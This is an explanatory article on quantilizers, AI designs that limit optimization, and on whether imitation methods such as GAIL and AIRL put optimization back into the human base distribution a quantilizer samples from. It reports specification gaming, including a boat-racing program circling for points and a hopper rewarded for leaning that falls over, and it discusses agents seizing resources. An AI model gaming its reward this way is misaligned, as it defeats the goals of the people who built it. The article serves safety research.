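# Do adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning put optimization into a quantilizer's base distribution?

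## Quantilizers and the human base distribution they rely on

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that limits how hard it pursues its goal. It scores actions with a utility function, a numerical measure of how well the goal is achieved, and draws one at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted distribution, usually the actions a human might take in its place. An ordinary goal-directed agent looks for the action with the highest expected score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 and described it in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization".

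Quantilizers limit optimization because utility functions leave things out. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it crashes the market in the process. Weak systems already exploit such omissions on a small scale. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases, including a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same speed boost because that earned more points than finishing the race.

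The safety of Taylor's design depends mostly on the trusted base distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of human behavior, so a machine has to learn it. Adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning do this by training a system to increase a learned score. This training may reintroduce, through the base distribution, the optimization that the quantilizer limits when it selects actions.

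### The definition and the 1/q bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution p over the available actions, a utility function U that ranks them, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It sorts the actions from highest to lowest expected utility and selects from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. Each selected action gets its base probability divided by q, and the rest get zero. If the last selected action would push the sum of base probabilities past q, it gets only enough probability to bring the new total to one. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the best action the base could produce.

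Suppose an agent has to make money with a client's savings, its utility function measures only profit, and q is 0.01.

| Plan | Profit | Human probability | 0.01-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the money in a savings account | 2% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 7% | 0.395 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Research undervalued companies | 12% | 0.004999 | 0.4999 | 0 |
| Trigger a market crash and bet on it | 400% | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

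The crash is the worst plan on the list and also the most profitable. A maximizer always chooses it, a human would choose it one time in a million, and the quantilizer chooses it one time in ten thousand.

That last figure is a ceiling, and it holds whatever the utility function says. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and c(a) for the action's cost, meaning harm that the utility function does not measure. Nobody needs to know what c is, only that it is never negative. Then:

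Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ p(a)·c(a)/q = E_p[c]/q

The first line follows from the definition, since an action gets at most its base probability divided by q. Multiplying by the cost and summing over actions gives the second line: the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. So when q is 0.01, a disaster that humans cause with probability one in a million has a probability of at most one in ten thousand under the quantilizer. The probability may well be lower. For example, the quantilizer would never have chosen the crash if it had been less profitable than the savings account.

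This works only if an "action" is the whole plan. If an agent quantilizes each of two successive steps with q = 0.01, a particular pair of steps can become 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and after a few more steps the ceiling is too high to be useful. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper showed ordinary quantilizers doing badly in repeated games. Carey handles multi-step tasks by treating a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, as a single "action".

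*Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build. But commenters under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, think it would be easy to build a rough version by drawing N samples from a language model or another imitator of humans, scoring them, and returning the best one. This "best-of-N" procedure can return an action only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the action's base probability. Best-of-100 can therefore raise an action's probability by at most a factor of 100, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

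### Why quantilizing is the best response to an unknown cost

Many other ways of staying close to the base distribution would also satisfy a bound like 1/q, but Taylor also proved an optimality result for quantilizers. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes this result in terms of an adversary who chooses the unknown cost function. If the adversary chooses the least convenient function that still assigns low expected cost to the average action from the base, quantilizing is the best strategy for getting high utility at low cost.

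Suppose an agent chooses each action a with probability P(a), the base distribution chooses it with probability p(a), and the expected cost under the base distribution is at most k. An adversary can find the action where P(a)/p(a) is largest, set its cost to k/p(a), and set every other cost to zero. The expected cost under the base distribution is then exactly k, so the constraint holds, but the agent's expected cost is k times the largest ratio. For a given k, the agent's worst case therefore depends only on that ratio. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility when the ratio is capped at 1/q, because it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

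In the extreme case, the base gives an action zero probability. The adversary can then assign that action as large a loss as it likes without changing the base's expected loss, so an agent with any chance of taking the action has no guaranteed bound on its own expected loss. Carey applies this to mixtures of imitation and optimization. When actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under the base. An algorithm that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of task reward and resemblance to the demonstrations therefore has unbounded worst-case loss.

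Staying close to a safe policy is now a common idea in machine learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, usually penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. It measures the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the starting policy's. The quantilizer's guarantee concerns the maximum of that ratio. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places both measures in one family of distances between distributions, where changing a single parameter moves from the average to the maximum. One commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks the important part of Taylor's work is the optimality theorem, not the general advice to stay near a safe policy. In the commenter's view, if a safe policy is easy to specify and the cost is completely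 unknown, one might as well quantilize.

All this assumes that cost is never negative. Carey considered the case without that assumption, where the part of the outcome that the utility function misses can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. Large hidden benefits and harms may then cancel out across ordinary human behavior. A quantilizer that picks a subset of that behavior can keep the harms and lose the benefits, and Carey shows that in this setting only pure imitation, with q = 1, retains any guarantee. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper lists the same weakness, which it describes as arising when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

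### Why the base is usually human behavior

The main difficulty, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, is defining a suitable measure over actions, one where a random draw from the top 1% will probably solve the task and a random draw from the whole distribution is still safe. These requirements conflict because a quantilizer can increase the probability of success, like that of disaster, by a factor of at most 1/q. If humans find a working solution once in ten thousand attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds one at most once in a hundred. If they find one once in a billion, the quantilizer is of no practical use. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from learned models, emphasizes this trade-off and concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful.

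The simplest base distribution, uniform over everything the agent could do, is unsafe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on why capable agents tend to gather resources and keep their options open, considers two sets of outcomes, the larger of which contains several copies of the smaller. It proves that, for most utility functions, a quantilizer with a uniform base is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one, and it proves the same tendency for agents that maximize outright. An agent with more resources can reach more outcomes, so sampling from the top few percent of a uniform base does little to remove the incentive to acquire resources.

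Human behavior does better on both counts, since people solve a great many tasks and seldom cause a catastrophe in the process. Taylor's abstract suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes the agent a compromise between a person and a maximizer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilizers to sequential decisions, also gives human choices as an example of the reference distribution, and describes that distribution as marking out the domain where the utility function is well-behaved. The reasoning is that whoever wrote the utility function had ordinary conduct in mind, so its omissions do little harm as long as the agent stays near such conduct.

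A human base distribution can still include harmful actions. If people doing a certain job cause a serious accident once in a thousand attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause one in every ten attempts and still be within the theorem's bound.

### Learning the base, and behavioral cloning

No one has a formula for the probability that a person given a particular task will carry out a particular plan. A learning algorithm has to estimate it from samples, such as recorded games, driving logs and text. The learned model is therefore distinct from the human distribution, which is the true distribution of what the demonstrators would do.

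The most direct way to learn the human distribution is behavioral cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a model that predicts a demonstrator's action from the situation. Training typically raises the log probability that the model gives to the actions people took. On average over the human data, this quantity is highest when the model's probabilities equal the human ones, so a perfectly successful clone would reproduce the human distribution. The clone acts by sampling from its own predictions, one step at a time. Pretraining a language model on human text has the same form, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes getting a base distribution this way, by prompting such a model to describe how a good person would do the task, though it warns that the model might produce someone who only believes themselves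 to be good.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using a flawed reward that either replaced the real objective or left out part of it. In one task, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the aim was to move forward and stay upright. The demonstrations were 901 human runs of a car-on-a-hill task, 3,835 of the hopper and 380 of a pinball game. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and cloned only the top fraction. Reinforcement learning agents trained on the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the hopper leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than those agents on all three tasks. Compared with cloning all the demonstrations, quantilizing did clearly better on the hopper at q = 0.01 but somewhat worse on the car and the pinball game. Carey notes that the theorem does not strictly cover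 any of these systems, because they had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the distribution that a true quantilizer would use.

Adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning start from the same recordings, but they learn a score from the data and train the imitator on that score by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning step raises the question of whether the base distribution contains optimization.

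### Three meanings of "optimization"

The complaint that a training method "puts optimization into the base" can mean different things. Taylor and colleagues, discussing how to make agents optimize less, concede that it is not clear how to measure optimization. Three meanings need to be distinguished here.

Nearly every modern learning algorithm optimizes during training by adjusting a model's parameters step by step to improve some score. Behavioral cloning does this as much as adversarial imitation does, but its score is the accuracy of the model's predictions, while the score in adversarial imitation is the reward that the model's behavior receives.

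Search inside the trained policy happens later, when the policy acts. A policy searches if it considers several options, estimates how well each would serve some internal objective, and picks accordingly. Researchers call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimizer. Humans also search, as when a chess player looks several moves ahead, and a system that reproduces the player's moves in unfamiliar positions may have to do something similar.

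A system puts extra probability on high-scoring plans if plans that rank high by some criterion are more common in its distribution than in the human one, whatever mechanism causes this. A quantilizer has this effect by design and in a known amount. At q = 0.01, plans in the top 1% of the human distribution become 100 times as common, which is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of selection. In an imitator, the same effect might be unintended, with the learned reward as the criterion and no known limit on the amount.

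Optimization during training, search inside the policy, and extra probability on particular plans can each occur without the others. A network trained to match the human distribution exactly gives no plan extra probability, even though its training involved a great deal of optimization and, if the human was a chess player, it may search at every move. A fixed table of responses does no search, but it can still choose an exploit a thousand times more often than a person would if training happened to write that exploit into the table. The 1/q bound depends only on probabilities and costs, so optimization during training and search inside the policy affect it only insofar as they change how likely the costly plans are.

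### What the theorem assumes about the base

Taylor's theorem does not require a base free of optimization in any of these senses. Carey, who restates the result with proofs, requires only that the demonstrations incur an average loss of at most some number k outside the stated utility function. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then get them right when demonstrating. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* likewise assumes that the expected cost under the reference distribution is below a fixed bound. MIRI's account of Taylor's paper is consistent with both, since the guarantee it reports compares the quantilizer's expected cost with the base's and does not mention how the base chooses its actions.

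The idea that the base should not optimize is an informal reason to expect its cost to be low. The usual argument, given in MIRI's announcement, is that a quantilizer will be less likely to seize resources or hand the task over to a maximizer if those actions are bizarre under the base distribution. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Imitation-based agent*, suggests more tentatively that imitation may remove many of the undesirable behaviors that come from being an agent with goals and that the imitated human would clearly not engage in. Plans that do great harm for a slightly higher score are rare and hard to find, so a process that does not look for them, as people mostly do not, will seldom find one.

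This seems sound as a rule of thumb, but it can fail in both directions. Random inputs to an airliner's controls involve no optimization and crash the plane, while an experienced pilot, who constantly searches for a better course, is a much safer base. The guarantee depends on the expected cost of the learned base distribution, because that is the one the quantilizer samples from. Evidence that an imitator contains search, or that its training involved reinforcement learning, therefore doesn't by itself show that the guarantee fails, and evidence that it contains no search doesn't show that the guarantee holds.

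## How adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning train an imitator

Behavioral cloning predicts each recorded decision, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain those decisions, and an imitator then acts on that reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as a shift from how an expert acts to why. Adversarial imitation grew out of IRL, but its reward does not have to explain the demonstrations. A classifier scores how closely the imitator's behavior resembles them, and reinforcement learning trains the imitator to raise that score. Whether the imitator stays close to the human distribution depends on what the score measures and how training uses it.

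### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations never pin down a single reward function. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behavior optimal, including the recorded one. People are also inconsistent, so there may be no useful reward under which all their choices are optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by modeling a distribution over behavior instead of a single best plan. They describe each trajectory ζ, a complete path through the environment, by a list of feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of highway or number of left turns. A list of weights θ turns these counts into a reward, and the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

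P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and a trajectory whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Of all the distributions whose average feature counts match the human data, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

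Learning consists of choosing the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The log probability of a trajectory is θ·f(ζ) − log Z(θ). The derivative of the first term is the trajectory's own feature counts, and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's average feature counts. Averaged over the demonstrations, this gives:

gradient = average human feature counts − average feature counts under the model

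If drivers average two hard left turns per trip and the model averages three, the update lowers the weight on hard left turns. Learning stops when the averages match.

Computing the model's average takes the most computation, because there are too many routes to list. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues works backward from the end of the trip and computes, for each state, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths that continue from there. These totals give the probability of each action, and a forward pass then computes how often the model visits each state. The backward pass is close to value iteration, a standard way of solving reinforcement learning problems, but it sums over actions where value iteration takes the maximum. Each change to the weights changes the route distribution, so every update requires solving a new planning problem.

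Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route with 22 feature counts. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. For a quantilizer, the probabilities matter more than the most likely route. The average log probability of real routes was −6.85 under this model and −7.91 under an earlier type of IRL model that assigns probabilities one action at a time. Real routes were therefore typically about three times as probable under the new model.

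The model matches the taxi drivers only on the listed features. If the drivers avoid a street for a reason that none of the 22 counts captures, the model can match every average and still use that street too often.

The 2008 model treats random environments only approximately. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles them properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL. In this version, the imitator maximizes its expected reward plus the entropy of its action choices. The entropy term keeps it from always taking the highest-scoring action.

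### Occupancy matching

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what policy results from running causal-entropy IRL and then training a policy on the learned reward. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state s and action a:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later visits count for less. A policy's total discounted reward is the sum of ρ_π(s,a)·r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same total under any reward function.

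Ho and Ermon proved that if IRL can choose any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Their proof treats imitation as finding the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy equals the demonstrator's at every state-action pair. The learned rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. If the imitator visits a pair too seldom, the reward there rises until the frequencies agree. So in the ideal case, reinforcement learning on a learned reward recovers the demonstrator's policy rather than one that outperforms it.

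This result assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state. Suppose couriers pass the same junction twice on each trip. Half of them turn left both times, and half turn right both times. An imitator without memory can match their occupancy measure by turning left with probability one half at each pass. Half of its trips then combine a left turn with a right turn, which no courier did. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, note that human demonstrators' choices may depend on more than the current state. This matters for a quantilizer because its "action" is a whole plan, and an imitator can match the frequency of each step without matching the frequency of each plan.

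Exact matching also fails with limited data. Recordings cover only a tiny part of a large environment, so an exact match would forbid every state-action pair missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the strict constraint with a penalty that grows smoothly with the difference between the two occupancy measures.

### The GAIL loop

Their practical algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), takes its penalty from generative adversarial networks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had trained one network to produce data, such as images, while a second network learned to tell its output from real data. In GAIL, the policy produces the behavior, and a discriminator D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon labeled the classes the other way round, but Santana (2025),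 in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most modern implementations use this convention. The objective is then:

min over π, max over D: E_human[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator raises the first two terms by giving high values to demonstrations and low values to the imitator's behavior. The policy lowers the second term by producing pairs with a high D. H(π) is the policy's entropy, and the number λ, zero or more, sets how strongly training favors varied behavior. Training repeats three steps:

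1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D goes up on the demonstrations and down on the new recordings.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward −log(1 − D), and adjust the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely.

The demonstrations stay the same, while the discriminator has to change along with the policy. In the third step, Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The algorithm does not limit the policy's distance from the human distribution, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

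Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true task reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however many demonstrations it was given. On the humanoid task, it matched the demonstrator, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target.

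These scores measure success at the task, and an imitator can score well without reproducing the demonstrator's distribution. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the demonstrators took, so its reinforcement learning is far more than a small correction to a cloned policy.

### The optimal discriminator and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

The policy's target becomes clear from what a perfect discriminator would output. Keep the policy fixed and let D take any value at each state-action pair. Scale both occupancy measures so that they sum to 1, and write h for the human frequency of a pair and m for the imitator's. That pair contributes the following to the objective:

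h·log D + m·log(1 − D)

The derivative with respect to D is h/D − m/(1 − D), which is zero when:

D* = h / (h + m)

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this optimal discriminator. It equals one half where the two frequencies are equal, zero for a pair that only the imitator visits, and one for a pair that only humans visit. Because D*/(1 − D*) = h/m, training a discriminator is a way to estimate the density ratio m/h, the imitator's probability divided by the human one, but only for single state-action pairs, not for whole plans.

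Substituting D* into the first two terms of the objective gives:

Σ h·log(h/(h + m)) + Σ m·log(m/(h + m)) = −log 4 + 2·JS(human, imitator)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from the human and imitator distributions to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum of log 2 when they do not overlap. Training a policy against an optimal discriminator therefore lowers the policy's JS divergence from the human occupancy measure, and without the entropy term the only optimum is an exact match.

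Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to the match if both models are flexible enough, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates act directly on the distribution in small steps. They acknowledge that real networks don't meet these conditions, because such networks cover a limited family of distributions and training adjusts their weights rather than the distribution directly. The argument therefore shows that the human distribution is the target of training, but not that a trained imitator reaches it.

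### AIRL and the form of its discriminator

When GAIL succeeds completely, D is one half everywhere and no longer contains any information about what the demonstrator was trying to do. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that remains usable after training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular form:

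D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Only the function f is learned. The other quantity, π(a|s), is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. AIRL trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to:

f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximizes f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. When D is one half everywhere, exp(f) equals π and the policy equals the demonstrator's, so f(s,a) is the log of the probability that the human demonstrator takes action a in state s.

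With f at this value, the average reward in any state is minus the KL divergence from the imitator's choices to the human ones. Its maximum is zero, and however powerful the reinforcement learner is, it can reach that maximum in every state only by copying the human policy. Without the entropy bonus, the same f would favor finding the most probable human trajectory and following it every time, which would not match the human distribution.

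Fu and colleagues considered this form of f a drawback. In some of their experiments with a changed environment, it only encouraged the policy to mimic the original behavior, even though that behavior no longer worked. They therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In this formula s′ is the next state and h is a learned function of the state. The terms with h absorb adjustments to the reward that do not affect which policy is optimal, so g can serve as a reward in new environments. AIRL performed about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and much better when it changed. A base distribution only needs to imitate the demonstrator, so a reward that works in new environments matters for a quantilizer mainly if the system uses that reward to plan after deployment.

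The theory behind AIRL is less settled than that behind GAIL. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that AIRL's discriminator contains the policy, so each policy update also changes the discriminator. As a result, the policy's objective does not match the policy's objective in any known adversarial game. The paper instead derives AIRL from a non-adversarial argument.

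### The common reward formulas

Implementations turn the discriminator's output into a reward in several ways. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones and the divergence that each reduces. These pairings assume that the discriminator is optimal and, as Orsini and colleagues add, that episodes are of equal length.

| Reward | With an optimal discriminator | Value when D = ½ | Sign | Divergence reduced |
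|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | log(1 + h/m) | 0.69 | Always positive | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D | −log(1 + m/h) | −0.69 | Always negative | One with no standard name |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | log(h/m) | 0 | Either | KL from imitator to human |

The AIRL reward is the sum of the other two. Each of the three rises with D, and each is constant across pairs once D is one half everywhere. If every episode has the same length, a constant reward gives the policy no reason to change. But if the imitator can prolong or end an episode, the sign of the constant matters. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the failures that result.

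The formulas differ most on actions that humans never take, where the GAIL reward falls to zero and the other two fall without limit. Orsini and colleagues note that, with a perfect discriminator, the KL divergence that AIRL reduces imposes an infinite penalty for visiting even one state that the demonstrator never visits. In theory, this makes the AIRL reward more suitable for a quantilizer's base distribution, because a quantilizer's guarantee doesn't cover actions that have zero probability under the human distribution.

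In practice, the AIRL reward may work less well than −log(1 − D) for human data. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings and found that the AIRL reward worked best when the demonstrations came from other reinforcement learning agents, but −log(1 − D) worked best when they came from people. They suspect that a bounded penalty helps when an exact match with human behavior is impossible. The evidence is weak because only two of their ten tasks used human data, but it is a reason not to assume that results from artificial demonstrators, such as Ho and Ermon's, carry over to people.

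Chirra and colleagues had a language model search for a better reward formula, judging candidates by the distance between the trained imitator's behavior and the demonstrations. On the game used for the search, the best formula reduced this distance by 20% compared with the GAIL reward. It does not correspond to any valid divergence, so there is no proof that the demonstrator's distribution is its optimum.

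### Two rounds worked by hand

An example with a single state illustrates the whole loop. At a T-junction, human drivers turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and never drive straight across the grass. The episode ends after the choice, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each action. The imitator starts by giving each action equal probability.

In each round, the discriminator D takes its optimal value h/(h + m), and each action receives a reward of −log(1 − D). One simple update rule for the policy, among many that would work, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

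| | Left | Right | Across the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human frequency | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Starting policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| D in round 1 | 0.677 | 0.474 | 0 |
| Reward in round 1 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Policy after round 1 | 0.517 | 0.317 | 0.167 |
| D in round 2 | 0.575 | 0.486 | 0 |
| Reward in round 2 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Policy after round 2 | 0.608 | 0.308 | 0.083 |

With this rule, each new probability is halfway between the old one and the human one. The rewards for left and right both approach 0.69, and the probability of driving across the grass halves every round. After ten rounds it is about one in 3,000. It never reaches zero, so its density ratio stays infinite even as the Jensen–Shannon divergence approaches zero.

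Convergence depends on taking small steps and refitting the discriminator. If the imitator instead fully maximized its reward under the first discriminator, it would always turn left, since left has the highest reward. The next discriminator would then give left a reward of only 0.53 and right an unlimited one, because only humans now turn right. The imitator would switch to always turning right, and it would keep alternating without settling at 70% and 30%. The learned reward therefore indicates which actions the current imitator takes too often or too rarely, rather than providing a fixed measure of how human an action is.

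The entropy term moves the optimum slightly away from the human distribution. With λ = 0.1, the best policy for the GAIL objective turns left with probability 0.67 and right with probability 0.33. It also drives across the grass about once in 2,000 times, because the entropy bonus for a very rare action outweighs the bounded penalty for taking it. The probability of crossing the grass shrinks extremely fast as λ falls. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks and tried 0.001 on the other, so the effect would have been negligible in their experiments.

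Behavioral cloning would solve this example directly by fitting the recorded frequencies of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The adversarial loop becomes useful when actions affect later states.

### Credit across time

Cloning and adversarial imitation both change a policy by raising or lowering the log probability of actions. The two gradients, leaving out the entropy term, are:

Cloning: the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the human's recorded pairs

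Adversarial imitation: the average of ∇log π(a|s)·Q(s,a) over the imitator's own pairs

Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the imitator collects starting with action a in state s. Cloning makes each recorded action more likely in the state where it occurred, and the loss for that step does not depend on what happened next. The reinforcement learner tries actions itself and credits each one for the later states it leads to.

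This difference accounts for much of GAIL's advantage when demonstrations are scarce. For example, an imitator of highway driving might sometimes drift onto the shoulder. People seldom drive there, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back, and a cloned policy's response is unreliable. A wrong response takes the car into situations even less like the recordings, so errors compound.

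Suppose that the adversarial imitator has 100 steps left, without discounting, and that it earns 0.69 per step in the lane and nothing on the shoulder. A violent swerve that returns it to the lane in one step earns nothing on that step but about 68 over the remaining 99. Staying on the shoulder earns nothing, so the update makes the swerve much more likely. A gentle return that takes three steps earns about 67. The reward therefore strongly favors returning to the lane, but differs little between humanlike and inhuman ways of doing so.

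In this case, credit across time recovers a human behavior that cloning missed, since real drivers do return to their lane. But the imitator learned how to return by trial and error, not from the recordings. Santana contrasts GAIL with DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts and the demonstrator then shows what to do in the states it reached. The demonstrator must therefore remain available during training. GAIL needs no further human input, but it relies instead on extensive trial and error and on whatever scores the discriminator happens to give in unfamiliar states.

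Maximum-entropy IRL also takes later rewards into account, because the probability of an action depends on the rewards of all the paths that begin with it. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, this would bring no advantage over cloning. The log probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log probabilities of its actions, plus terms for the environment that the policy cannot affect, so a perfect clone would also reproduce complete plans correctly. With limited data and imperfect models, the methods produce different errors.

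### Uses in robotics, driving simulation and language models

Humanoid robotics now commonly uses a variant called adversarial motion priors, in which a discriminator compares short stretches of the robot's movement with reference motions, usually recorded from people. *DAMP* (2026), a system for humanoid walking, trains on a weighted sum of a task reward and the discriminator's "style" reward. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses four discriminators, one for each direction of dodging, and keeps the style reward between 0 and 1. Because these controllers also optimize a task, they are not meant to be samples of human behavior. Their reward has the same form as the mixtures of imitation and optimization for which Carey found no bound on the worst-case loss. Controllers can also learn the wrong style. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports that training walking and running together produced fast walking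 with long strides instead of natural running, so its developers trained the two separately. *HuMBLE* (2026) avoids adversarial training, partly because it is sensitive to the scale of the reward and the design of the discriminator.

Driving simulation is closer to what a quantilizer needs, because its purpose is to reproduce ordinary traffic. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses AIRL to derive a reward from real driving data, and *DecompGAIL* (2025) adapts GAIL to scenes with many interacting road users. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), developers can either use the imitator as a simulated driver or train new drivers on the learned reward.

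With language models, the demonstrations are written answers or worked reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi and Astorga, 2025) infers a reward for individual reasoning steps from expert examples. Training on this reward beat supervised learning in most of the settings tested, and using it to choose among sampled answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the discriminator to named properties of a response so people can inspect what it rewards. Other methods use demonstrations of answers alone. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model reasons before answering while a critic learns to tell its answers from an expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also trains reasoning without examples of it. The adversarial reward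 in these two systems pulls the model's answers toward the human ones but does not directly reward reaching them by human reasoning.

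## The view that only resemblance to humans is optimized

Adversarial imitation adds harmful optimization to a base distribution only if its reward favors something other than human behavior. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a form of adversarial training that seems to reward only resemblance to human behavior. The mathematics of adversarial training and later work on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty support the argument. The argument also requires an imitator that can match the people it imitates.

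### Christiano's imitation game

Christiano's game has three players. Hugh is a human who performs a task, such as writing an explanatory document. Arthur is an AI system that learns to imitate Hugh, and Eva is an AI system that learns to tell their work apart. In GAIL's terms, Hugh is the demonstrator, Arthur the policy and Eva the discriminator. Unlike GAIL's demonstrator, Hugh also adapts. He must always complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will attribute to Arthur.

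In everyday use, Arthur picks an action and the system carries it out. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the system pauses before carrying out the action. Hugh then decides what he would do, without seeing Arthur's choice, and Eva guesses which of the two actions is Arthur's. A correct guess earns Eva one point and costs Arthur one, and a wrong guess does the reverse. Arthur always picks the action that would have the highest expected score if such a round were certain to happen.

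Arthur's score therefore depends only on Eva's guess, which she makes before the action has any effect. Making money, acquiring resources or even completing the task raises Arthur's score only to the extent that it makes the action look like Hugh's. Christiano concludes that "all of the optimization power is in Hugh's decisions" about how to do the task, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe seem much less likely. This claim is about what training rewards, and Arthur may still search over options when it acts, as Hugh does.

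GAIL fits this description less well because it rewards its policy for the later states that its actions lead to, as with the car that learns to steer back into its lane. The imitator therefore optimizes for outcomes, though only for outcomes that look human. Christiano's claim applies fully when the discriminator judges a complete output before anyone acts on it. A quantilizer could work this way, since its "action" is a whole plan, but the discriminator would then have to predict what the plan would do.

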